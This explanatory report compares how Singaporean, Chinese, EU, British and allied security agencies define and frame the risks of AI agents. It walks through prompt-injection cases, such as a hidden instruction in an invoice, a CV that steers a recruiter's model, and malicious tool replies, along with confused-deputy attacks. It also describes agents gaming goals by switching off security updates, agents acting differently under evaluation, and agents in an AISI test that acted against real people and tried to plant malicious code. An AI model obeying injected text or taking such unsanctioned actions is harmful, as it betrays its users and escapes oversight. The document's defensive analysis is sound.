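# How security agencies outside the United States frame the risks of agentic AI

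## What agentic AI is and which agencies assess its risks

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps, uses tools and takes actions towards a goal without continuous human direction. For example, an agent can pay an invoice that a chatbot could only explain. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and do office work, and some phones come with assistants that operate other apps. "Agentic AI" is the general name for these systems, whether one agent works alone or several share a task.

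Since October 2025, government bodies in Singapore, China, the European Union and the English-speaking countries have published guidance on the risks of agentic AI. They describe the technology in much the same way, but their definitions of an agent differ, and their papers range from plain advice to policy backed by a regulator. Similar wording in two documents can therefore mean quite different things for a company that uses agents.

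### How an agent pays an invoice

Suppose a small company sets up an agent to read its accounts inbox and pay suppliers. At the core is a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text and that its makers trained on enormous amounts of it. The model cannot open an email or move money; ordinary software around it does those things. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the work of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists the other parts. They include standing instructions, a memory, tools (here the mailbox, the order database and the link to the bank) and limits on what the agent may do with those tools. The parts work in a loop:

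1. An email arrives with an invoice attached. The software joins the company's instructions, the text of the email and any useful notes from memory into one long piece of text, and passes it to the model.
2. The model outputs a plan and a first step, which is to look up purchase order 4417.
3. The software checks that the agent has permission to use the order database, runs the search and adds the result to the text.
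4. The model outputs the next step, a payment of £400. The software checks permissions again, sends the money and adds the bank's confirmation.
5. The loop runs until the model outputs that the task is complete. The software may then save a note for next month.

The model receives both the company's instructions and a stranger's email as text, and it cannot reliably tell which to follow. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an invoice might contain white text on a white background with an instruction to forward the last fifty invoices to an outside address. A false account number on the same invoice would be ordinary fraud, which might also fool a clerk. The standard official example comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance that the Australian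 Signals Directorate published with five partner agencies on 1 May 2026. In it, attackers put instructions into phishing emails so that an agent monitoring the inbox downloads malware.

The stranger who sent the invoice has no access to the company's bank account, but the agent does. If the email gets the agent to pay, the stranger has in effect used the agent's access. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program with wide access that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. The joint guidance gives a larger example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the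 agent's trusted identity.

Two older ideas from computer security limit the damage. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. The invoice agent needs to read one inbox and the order database, and to pay existing suppliers up to some limit, but it does not need to add new suppliers or see the payroll. Organisations tend to break this rule in mundane ways, and the six agencies mention a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Zero trust is a design in which the system checks every request anew and trusts no user, device or program by default. The system would therefore check a £40,000 payment at noon even if it had approved a £400 payment from the same agent that morning.

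Both ideas only restrict what the model can do after it has been fooled; they don't make it harder to fool. A dishonest supplier on the approved list could still send a false bill for less than the limit and be paid.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent can have a huge action-space and very little autonomy, for example if it can pay any sum to anyone, but only after a person agrees to each payment.

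### Attacks on agents, harm by agents and attacks with agents

Official papers on "agentic AI risk" often cover three subjects without separating them. The first is attacks on an agent, such as the hidden line in the invoice. The second is harm that an agent does without an attacker. It might mistake a payment reminder for a new bill and pay twice. In an example from the joint guidance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates to avoid reboots. The third is attackers' use of agents as weapons. Criminals might use their own agents to probe the company's network or write thousands of convincing false invoices, even if the company uses no agents itself.

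Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, whether it has been hijacked or has made a mistake. Filters for hidden instructions can help prevent hijacking but not mistakes. Limits on a company's own agent don't restrain agents that belong to someone else. To defend against those, the company needs quick patching and good detection, and the firms that supply the models need to watch for misuse.

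The six agencies state that they cover threats to agents and risks from agents' behaviour, which mostly excludes attackers' own agents. The two categories they cover overlap. Their worked example of bad behaviour is really an attack on an agent, specifically a confused deputy attack. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs software patches to apply an update and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

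China's main policy document on agents, the Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026, covers all three subjects. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, item 8 lists data poisoning, which requires an attacker, alongside "loss of operational control", which does not. (The version in AppSec Adventures' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) has "operational instability" instead.) Item 10 covers the use of agents for automated attacks and fraud. Language may partly explain the mix, because the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety", or protection from accidental harm, and "security", according to a translator's note in *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It can't be the whole explanation, since the English-speaking agencies have two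 words and still mix the subjects.

### The bodies that write the guidance

The partners in the joint guidance are all cyber agencies, whose job is to defend networks. They are the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK. All except CISA are signals-intelligence services, which intercept foreign communications, or part of one; the British centre is part of GCHQ. The agencies know a great deal about how hostile states break into networks, some of it secret, but they have little direct power over private companies. CISA can issue binding directives to US federal civilian agencies, but the joint guidance is not one of those, and companies cannot be fined merely for ignoring it.

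Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) is a civilian body with statutory powers over the owners of critical computer systems, but it did not issue its paper on agents under those powers. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, advises and coordinates but does not regulate AI.

AI safety or security institutes are newer and have a different role. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. It relies largely on developers for access. It can publish its findings and warn ministers, but it cannot stop a model's release. China has no close equivalent. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs treats a network called CnAISDA as the nearest one and expects a new international body, WAIO, to take over its role.

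Regulators can impose binding requirements. The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces rules for online services, which require some AI providers to register their algorithms and carry out security assessments. It issued the Implementation Opinions with the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. As those partners' roles would suggest, the document promotes agents as well as restraining them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that officials want agents used in 19 fields. IMDA, which regulates telecoms and media in Singapore and also promotes the digital industry, wrote its framework for agents as voluntary guidance.

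Standards committees write technical specifications but cannot issue fines. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, matters most here, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it the country's most influential AI standards body. It is not very independent. According to the official announcement in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drew up its latest AI safety framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, and Geopolitechs regards the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence. TC260's papers therefore have little legal force but are probably a decent guide to what the regulator will want.

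### Advice, policy, standards and law

The joint guidance and both Singaporean papers are advisory. Organisations can choose not to follow them, although a court, an insurer or a large customer might later ask why. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes IMDA's framework as non-binding.

A policy document such as the Implementation Opinions sets priorities for ministries and local officials and gives companies notice of what is coming. The lawyer Maggie Meng writes in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives* that the Implementation Opinions give companies "clear boundaries and enforcement bases". That seems too strong, because in much of the document officials are asked to "explore", "study" or "improve" things. The firmest passage, on registration, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors, relies on existing laws and regulations for its authority.

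Technical standards are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, describes China's standards and specifications for agents as "soft law", generally non-binding but a useful guide for businesses. The law firm Morrison Foerster puts TC260's practice guide on agents in the same category. Some standards could become mandatory in healthcare, transport, media and public security, where the Implementation Opinions support such a requirement.

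Binding law carries penalties, and much of it already applies to agents even though it isn't specifically about them. Meng lists nine Chinese laws and measures, plus one draft, that are relevant to agents. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, limits the handling of personal data to what is necessary, which is similar to the security principle of least privilege. This law fits agents awkwardly, because an agent with general permission to use a computer may open files its owner never thought about, and Meng asks what informed consent can mean in that case. The European Union's AI Act is also binding.

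A document's tone is a poor guide to its force. The six agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, but they cannot make anyone comply. The Chinese text repeatedly uses the word "explore", though one of the bodies that wrote it can write the rules that follow.

### Three definitions of an agent

The joint guidance describes agentic systems as ones that "fundamentally rely on an AI model" to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and act. Unlike earlier LLM systems, they can pursue loosely specified goals, act autonomously and make long-term plans. The agencies deal mainly with agents built on language models. The invoice agent fits this description, but a script that pays every bill with a matching order number does not, even if it has the same access to the bank, because it doesn't rely on an AI model. An agent that waits for a person's approval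 at every step is a borderline case, since the agencies describe these systems as meant to run without continuous human intervention.

IMDA says there is "no consensus" on what an agent is, but describes one as a system with "some degree" of independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Its framework focuses on agents built on generative AI, though IMDA notes that others run on fixed rules or other kinds of neural network. The phrase "some degree" makes the description broad. IMDA's scale of human involvement runs from agents that only propose actions, each of which a person reviews and approves, to agents that a person merely observes. The framework therefore clearly covers agents that need approval for every action, which are a borderline case under the joint guidance.

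The Implementation Opinions define agents as intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The definition doesn't mention a goal, a plan or any particular technology; large models come up only in the next sentence, as background. Physical machines can also count as agents. In the version that AppSec Adventures reposted, the items on applications cover cars, home appliances and consumer robots, and then "embodied" agents for warehouse work, childcare, security patrols and the disposal of hazardous materials. The other two definitions would cover a patrol robot only if an AI model of the right kind steered it, and were clearly written with office software in mind.

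Read literally, the Chinese wording would also exclude an agent that has no memory and starts afresh on each task, though nothing suggests that officials intend this. In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a translation of the Cyberspace Administration's briefing, an official names phone assistants, assistants built into other devices and cloud-based agents as the typical products. The official also cites a national target of more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 for agents, new smart devices and similar applications. A broad definition suits that target because more products count towards it.

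The Chinese term for "agent" may reinforce this approach. DigiChina separates words that use 代理, a proxy who acts on someone's behalf, from a group that includes 智能体, roughly "intelligent entity", and stresses independence. The Implementation Opinions use 智能体. The approach also has some support abroad. *AI Agents*, a page by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards, describes agents by their perception, memory, planning and use of tools. DigiChina cites Chinese state media reports that a Chinese government institute led the work on the ITU's 2025 standard for evaluating agents.

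### The main documents since October 2025

Singapore acted first. Its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) released a draft addendum on securing agentic AI (*CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners in Securing Agentic AI*, 2025), and ministers then launched a governance framework at Davos (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* gives the date of TC260's guide for organisations that deploy or use agents.

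| Date | Document | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Draft addendum on securing agentic AI | CSA, Singapore | Draft advice, open for comment until the end of December |
| 22 January 2026 | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA, Singapore | Voluntary |
| 1 May 2026 | Joint guidance | Six agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US | Advice |
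| 8 May 2026 | Implementation Opinions | Three Chinese government bodies | Policy document |
| 20 May 2026 | Version 1.5 of the Singapore framework, after feedback from more than 60 companies | IMDA, Singapore | Voluntary |
| 1 July 2026 | Security guidelines for deploying and using agents | TC260, China | Non-binding practice guide |
| 14 September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, China | Non-binding framework |

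The last entry, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. TC260 has released a new version every September since 2024, so English-language commentary on Chinese risk categories quickly goes out of date, and commentary from 2025 describes version 2.0 or earlier.

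## The UK and its allies: agent risk as a problem of access and IT security

In the joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies treat an AI agent mainly as software with access to other software. They sort its risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Much of their advice is to limit an agent's access, recheck that access at each use and record what the agent does. The categories mark where something can go wrong rather than separate kinds of harm, and they overlap enough that several of the agencies' own examples would fit two or three of them.

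### The five categories

Privilege risks come from the permissions an agent holds, which limit how much damage it can do, whether it makes a mistake or an attacker is steering it. Organisations often grant too much access at the start to save trouble, as with the procurement agent, or an agent inherits a role designed for another purpose. The agencies call this "privilege compromise", a confusing name because it can happen without an attacker. If agent A trusts everything it receives from agent B, an attacker who takes over B can also use A's permissions.

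The agencies also treat agent identity as a problem of access and IT security. Agents use secret keys or tokens to log in to services and to each other. If five agents share one key that never changes, a thief who copies it can pose as any of them. Detection software may miss the thief, because it flags unusual behaviour and the requests appear to be normal ones from a known agent. The agencies therefore want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, with credentials that expire when its job is done.

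Design and configuration risks are about when and where a system enforces its permissions. The joint guidance gives the example of a company whose agent sorts customer-support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker later takes over the component, the system still holds the old "allow" decision, so the attacker can reach account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time. The agent is poorly isolated from the company's other agents, and the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. The language model plays almost no part in the attack, and much the same could happen to a badly configured payroll program.

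The model matters far more for behaviour risks. An agent may satisfy the letter of its goal through a loophole, such as switching off security updates to keep a system running. It may misread a vague request, or chain tools together in an order nobody planned. The agencies also list deception here, along with prompt injection and poisoned training data. The last two are attacks, so the category groups failures by their effect on the agent's conduct rather than by their cause. The agencies' remedies also look weakest here. They recommend adversarial testing and training in simulated environments, but concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

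Structural risks arise from the connections among agents, tools and outside data. For example, one agent might plan, another look things up and a third carry out the plan. A small fault in the software that coordinates them makes them replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks, until the extra traffic strains the system's resources. Parts of the system fail, an agent invents output, and the next agent accepts it as true. An agent in this degraded system then picks a malicious third-party tool. Instructions in the tool's reply compromise another agent, and the attacker reaches sensitive data through a 

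chain of failures that no single bug explains.

Attackers can make an agent more likely to pick their tool by giving it a name similar to that of a legitimate tool. They can also describe it persuasively, since agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The agencies therefore recommend that tool descriptions follow a standard format and avoid persuasive language.

Accountability risks appear when someone has to work out what happened. If several agents together approve a wrong payment, each has made only part of the decision, and the records are scattered among them. Running the same prompt again may not reproduce the error, because the model's output varies. The logs can be huge and repetitive, and some tools act outside the monitored area. These problems make it hard to find the cause and assign responsibility, but they don't cause the wrong payment. The agencies also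 put hallucination, meaning plausible but false output from a model, in this category. That seems an odd fit, since an invented account number does harm straight away.

### The agent that deletes the firewall logs

The agencies' main example of a behaviour risk is a patching agent that deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider asks it to. The example shows their way of thinking better than any of the definitions. To make patching easy, the organisation lets the agent write to any part of the file system. The insider is not in the privileged IT group and has no permission to delete the logs, but can get the agent to do it. The logs record which connections the firewall allowed and which it blocked, so they are among the first evidence an investigator would want to see.

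The failure was in authorisation. The system allowed the deletion because the agent had permission, and nothing checked whether the insider who requested it did too. The model interpreted the request correctly, the request contained no hidden text, and a model that followed instructions perfectly would also have deleted the logs. A more cautious model might have flagged the request, but administrators sometimes clear logs for good reasons, and the wording alone doesn't show who sent it.

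Any one of several recommendations in the joint guidance would have prevented this, and none requires the organisation to know anything about how a language model works. The organisation could have let the agent write only to the files that patches change, or checked the caller's identity against a list of authorised users. It could also have run the agent in an enclave with no write access to logs, or held every request to delete logs until a person had reviewed it.

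Suppose instead that an administrator with full rights asks the agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the firewall logs because they are large. The check on the caller would pass. The enclave would still protect the logs, but only because someone had thought to protect them beforehand. If the agent deleted the only copy of a customer database instead, the organisation would have needed to foresee that too. Access limits work well against people who borrow an agent's permissions, but they protect against the agent's own bad judgement only where someone has listed what needs protecting.

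### The case for treating AI systems as IT systems

The six agencies write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems", and they want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security practice, not as a separate discipline. The best argument for this is that an agent can affect the world only through ordinary channels such as files, network connections and login credentials. Security teams already know how to restrict, monitor and close those channels, and they can do so even when nobody understands why a model produced a given output, as is often the case.

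There is also an organisational argument for treating agent risk as part of IT security. An attacker might use a phishing email to steer an agent, then use the agent to reach a database. If one team handles "AI risk" and another handles the network, each sees only part of the attack. The agencies similarly observe that information flows continuously between AI and non-AI systems, which makes the risks hard to separate. An established security team also has an incident plan and the authority to disconnect systems.

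Recent experience gives some support to treating agent risk as a problem of access and IT security. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test in July. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Fairly ordinary security stopped it. General monitoring flagged strange traffic, staff ended the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and a human maintainer refused the code. The institute then announced similarly ordinary changes, chiefly tighter network controls and live monitoring.

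The same incident also shows a weakness in treating agent risk as a problem of access and IT security. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access to let them download tools, so they had not broken out of anything. It had not anticipated that they would direct that access at real people. IT security measures can block internet access, but someone must first see a reason to block it, and for an agent that means predicting what it might do. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

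The agencies know that agents are unusual software. They note that rules designed for human staff don't always work for agents, and that agents may behave differently under evaluation. They recommend that organisations use System Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for danger in the interactions between components as well as in faulty parts, for safety and security together. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes risks that "differ" from those of traditional software or generative AI on its web page for the guidance. The premise still holds if it is a claim about who should manage the risk and with what tools. It would be wrong as a claim that agents bring no new kind of failure, but the agencies don't quite make that claim.

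### Low-risk tasks only

The most restrictive advice in the joint guidance is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since an organisation might be able to simplify or drop it. They reason that nobody can yet test agents reliably, so until methods and standards mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

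Taken literally, the advice would rule out the invoice agent, which handles bank details and moves money. It would also rule out the agents in most of the agencies' own examples, which approve purchases, open customer accounts or patch every device in a company. This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. In their conclusion the agencies recommend "beginning with" low-risk tasks, and elsewhere they describe how to increase an agent's autonomy in stages and which approvals to require for "high stakes actions". An organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would have no such actions to approve. "Only" is probably best read as a strong warning about where to start.

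Practice in 2026 has gone well past that starting point, as the agencies acknowledge. They open their guidance by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, and CISA (2026), announcing the guidance, wrote of agents in "mission-critical environments". In June a British minister described AISI's red-teaming study, in which testers attacked agents to find their weaknesses. According to the minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities across sectors including finance, healthcare and customer support. That number doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many organisations had them. If anything, it supports the agencies' caution. But the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks gives little help to a hospital or bank that already runs an agent and needs to know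 how to make it safer.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since published interim advice that is more usable for such organisations. It appeared on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, and is aimed mainly at organisations whose agents have a lot of autonomy. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that an organisation first decides how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk it will accept, and only then chooses its security controls. The NCSC advises running every agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. It sets out four levels of network access, ranging from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. A similar scale covers the hardware, up to dedicated machines.

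Some of the advice clearly comes from people who have run agents. Turner suggests that organisations keep early experiments to office hours, when staff can watch. They should also repeat critical instructions during long tasks, because the software may compress the text that the model works from and lose a constraint. "Pulling the plug" may mean cutting the agent's network access and its link to the model, since stopping one process might not be enough. The centre also warns against relying on a model's built-in safeguards, or on prompts alone.

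In September the centre went further and encouraged defenders to use agents themselves. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* discusses unlocking "the potential of agentic cyber defence". An agent that defends a network needs to see sensitive logs and alerts and, to be very useful, may need the power to disconnect machines. It is hard to call that a low-risk, non-sensitive task. The centre has not withdrawn the May advice, but its later papers make more sense if the tasks an agent may be given depend on the strength of the security controls around the agent.

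### An Australian-led document with two American authors

Two of the six agencies behind the joint guidance, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), are American, so the guidance is only partly a view from outside the United States. Australia appears to have led the work. Its government holds the copyright, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security writes in *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* that it "joined" the Australian agency. The NSA used the same verb in its announcement, preserved in Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*.

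The joint guidance draws heavily on American material, though. At the end, the agencies list 20 of their own resources for further reading: eleven from CISA or the NSA, five Australian, two British, two Canadian and none from New Zealand. The recommendations also draw on American standards for zero trust and on CISA's work on software "bills of materials", which list the components in a program. The guidance is best described as an allied position that the US government shares. Where it differs from Chinese or Singaporean guidance, the US is on the same side as its allies.

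Among the partners' separate papers, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's mostly summarise the joint guidance, but New Zealand's address attackers' use of AI, which the joint guidance largely leaves out. NCSC-NZ's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), published in April, concerns models that can discover software flaws and so let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, advises that effective security controls remain the best line of defence. The British centre gives the same advice in a November post, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The allies therefore cover attackers' agents in separate papers, but recommend much the same remedy as in the joint guidance.

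### Why prompt injection cannot be fixed as SQL injection was

The most distinctive British contribution predates the joint guidance. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC (which withholds the surname), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles a problem they have already solved.

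SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website has a box for order numbers, and a careless developer pastes whatever customers type straight into a database command. A visitor can then type an order number followed by some SQL, and the database will run that too, which might return every customer's records. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the command with an empty slot and sends the customer's text separately to fill it. The database engine treats anything in the slot as data, so that text can never run as a command.

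A language model has no separate slot for data. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, which may lead the recruiter's model to approve the application. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritise their instructions, or scan for attacks. These measures reduce the risk, but they add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. Blocking known phrases works least well because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

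David C concludes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly fixed in the way SQL injection was. This judgement is based on how current models work, and would need revising if someone built a model that kept instructions and data apart internally.

The post then calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can usually fix a confused deputy by checking on whose behalf it is acting, as the patching agent's owners should have done. Prompt injection makes this check much harder because the legitimate user's request and the attacker's are mixed in the same text. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and to rely on limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model. One simple rule, which David C credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that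 when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

This rule severely limits the invoice agent. A stranger who sends an invoice has no right to make payments from the company's account, so the agent should not have that right while the model is reading the invoice. The company could have the model extract only the order number and the amount, and have an ordinary program compare them with the purchase order and pay only the bank account already on file. A hidden instruction could still corrupt the extracted figures, but it could not add a new payee or forward old invoices to an outside address. The company would lose some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive. David C suggests that an LLM may not be suitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

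The joint guidance, which the British centre signed five months later, is consistent with this but less direct. The six agencies recommend prompt injection filters and a clear hierarchy of instructions among many other measures, and they note that controls on input only "partially mitigate" the common risks. A reader could conclude that a good filter matters about as much as a good design. David C ranks design above filters, and warns buyers to be wary of any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection.

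The post ends with the history of SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. If the argument about tokens is right, this wave would be harder to end, because there is no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt.

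### The centre advises, the institute tests

In Britain two bodies share the work on AI security. In an answer of October 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister said that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides tools and guidance for organisations, while the AI Security Institute researches risks. In another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government lists cyber misuse, chemical or biological risks and autonomous AI capabilities among the institute's subjects. Roughly speaking, the NCSC is the body that advises companies on what to let a model do.

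AISI and the NCSC therefore look at agents under very different conditions. AISI wants to see the most a model can do, so in its July cyber test it gave agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. The NCSC would advise a business to do nearly the opposite. Such tests show what agents can do but are a poor guide to how often they would do it in an office, as AISI says of its own incident.

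Events in August 2026 showed how work passes from AISI to the NCSC. AISI published its account of the incident and referred organisations to the NCSC for practical guidance. On 4 August the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, responded to the recent incidents by saying that detection after the fact "will not be enough" and that established cyber security fundamentals remain essential (UK Defence Journal, *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*). The interim advice on agents followed, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026). It includes measures that AISI, which had been running agents itself, had just adopted, such as live monitoring and tighter limits on network access.

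The two overlap somewhat. AISI's red-teaming study covered customer-support agents as well as frontier dangers, and Turner reports that the NCSC has been experimenting with agents while it prepares formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

AISI's lack of power to stop a release has drawn criticism in Parliament. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that AISI had tested both models before launch and that the government had worked with the NCSC on advice to companies and regulators. The exchange appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

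## The European Union: fast automated attacks and product regulation

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had something close to the power that the British peer asked for. It can fine the company behind one of the most advanced general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act's rules on systemic risk and, in extreme cases, order the model off the European market. That power covers models, but an agent also has tools, permissions and a company that chose to deploy it, and in Europe different bodies deal with each of those. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, writes mostly about attackers who use AI. The German and French cyber agencies write about how to build software around a model that nobody should trust. EU law regulates products, uses and sectors, and has no separate category for agents.

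### ENISA on attacks at machine speed

On 7 July ENISA (2026) published a short paper, *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, which treats agents mainly as a means of attack. When somebody finds a software flaw, the software's maker writes a fix (a patch), and thousands of organisations install it at their own pace. Until they do, anyone who can turn the flaw into a working attack can break in. Building such an attack used to take a skilled person a long time, which gave defenders what ENISA calls a "grace period". ENISA believes the gap between discovery and attack has shrunk from years to months, and now potentially to hours or minutes. Some of those it consulted expect attackers to have a working attack before a fix exists.

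ENISA lists eight structural challenges, although it announces seven, and several overlap. Many are about the volume of work. AI makes flaws easy to find, so reports arrive faster than people can check them, and people must also check that AI-written patches don't add new flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, closed their disclosure programme in January because they couldn't cope with the volume and noise. Companies have since told ENISA that the reports are much better, which leaves maintainers with more real flaws to fix. Minor flaws also matter more, because an attacker can chain several of them into one working attack.

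Publishing a patch can help attackers, who can compare the program before and after the fix to find the flaw. Very old systems may never get a patch, and organisations are often too slow to approve one that exists, a problem ENISA calls the "Authority Gap". Attackers can also avoid having to exploit a flaw before it is patched by hiding malicious code in a trusted software update, which puts them inside the network from the start. The remaining item on ENISA's list, more secure software development, is a remedy rather than a problem.

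ENISA largely responds by recommending more automation for defenders. It wants security teams to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes, and it expects providers of critical services may have to let software install patches without waiting for approval. This is in tension with the joint guidance, whose main example of bad behaviour is a patching agent with too much access. ENISA worries that an automatic update might break a system or introduce a bug, while the six agencies worry that someone might get the patching agent to do something else entirely. A hospital that patches as fast as ENISA recommends would also need the six agencies' advice on permissions.

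ENISA's paper gives very little space to the agents that an organisation runs for itself. It tells defenders to secure "agentic endpoints", meaning computers on which agents operate, and the web browsers that agents use, because both are new targets. It gives no advice on prompt injection. The limited coverage probably reflects the paper's subject more than any disagreement with other agencies. ENISA's head, Juhan Lepassaar, discussed agents in an interview that Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026) summarises. He blamed trouble with agents on people who give them too much freedom, overlook what their tools can do or make design mistakes. The joint guidance covers much the same problems under privilege and design.

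### Where the figures come from

Much of the urgency in ENISA's paper comes from two figures. Attackers can build an attack on a newly disclosed flaw within 15 minutes, and the median time from first access to data theft has fallen to 72 minutes. The paper's footnote cites a story on SecurityBrief, a trade news site. The two figures also measure different things. The 15-minute figure is a speed attackers can reach, which may be far from their usual speed. The 72 minutes start when attackers are already inside, so that figure depends on how well victims divide up their networks as well as on how fast anyone finds flaws.

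Several of ENISA's other claims come from security companies. It cites Palo Alto Networks, which sells monitoring software, for the finding that in 75 per cent of breaches the victim had logs that should have revealed the intruder. It cites a blog post by Suzu Labs on attacks that come before a fix, and one by AISLE for the claim that skilled people can get comparable results from existing models. Such firms have a commercial interest in causing alarm, but some of them investigate many intrusions that no public body sees, so their figures are useful even if they are unlikely to be representative.

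The most dramatic figure comes from an unnamed industry representative, who told ENISA that their organisation went from about 80 catalogued flaws in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day once it used frontier AI tools. The paper does not indicate how typical this organisation is.

ENISA's own incident records give a calmer picture. Its *Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026), published in September, attributes 51.3 per cent of recorded activity to denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. The summary describes AI as one more tool that criminals, state-backed groups and propagandists were adopting. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the records cover 8,257 incidents, mostly from open sources, and stop at the end of 2025.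 They therefore can't confirm or refute a forecast about models released later. A further ENISA assessment, from November, covers both years. Its findings, as listed in *European cyber security watchdog* (Kitson, 2026), mostly describe better versions of old attacks: more convincing phishing, deepfakes, fake websites and a quicker search for flaws.

### A French assessment from before Mythos

In February, the French cyber agency, ANSSI, was much less worried than ENISA was by July. ANSSI's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026) is a review of the threat in 2025 by its incident-response arm, CERT-FR. ANSSI knew of no AI system that could carry out every stage of an attack alone, no AI-assisted attack on a French target, and no proven case of attackers exploiting a zero-day (a flaw with no published fix) that AI had found. It cited tests of about fifty models, of which only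 three produced a working exploit, and those took many hours.

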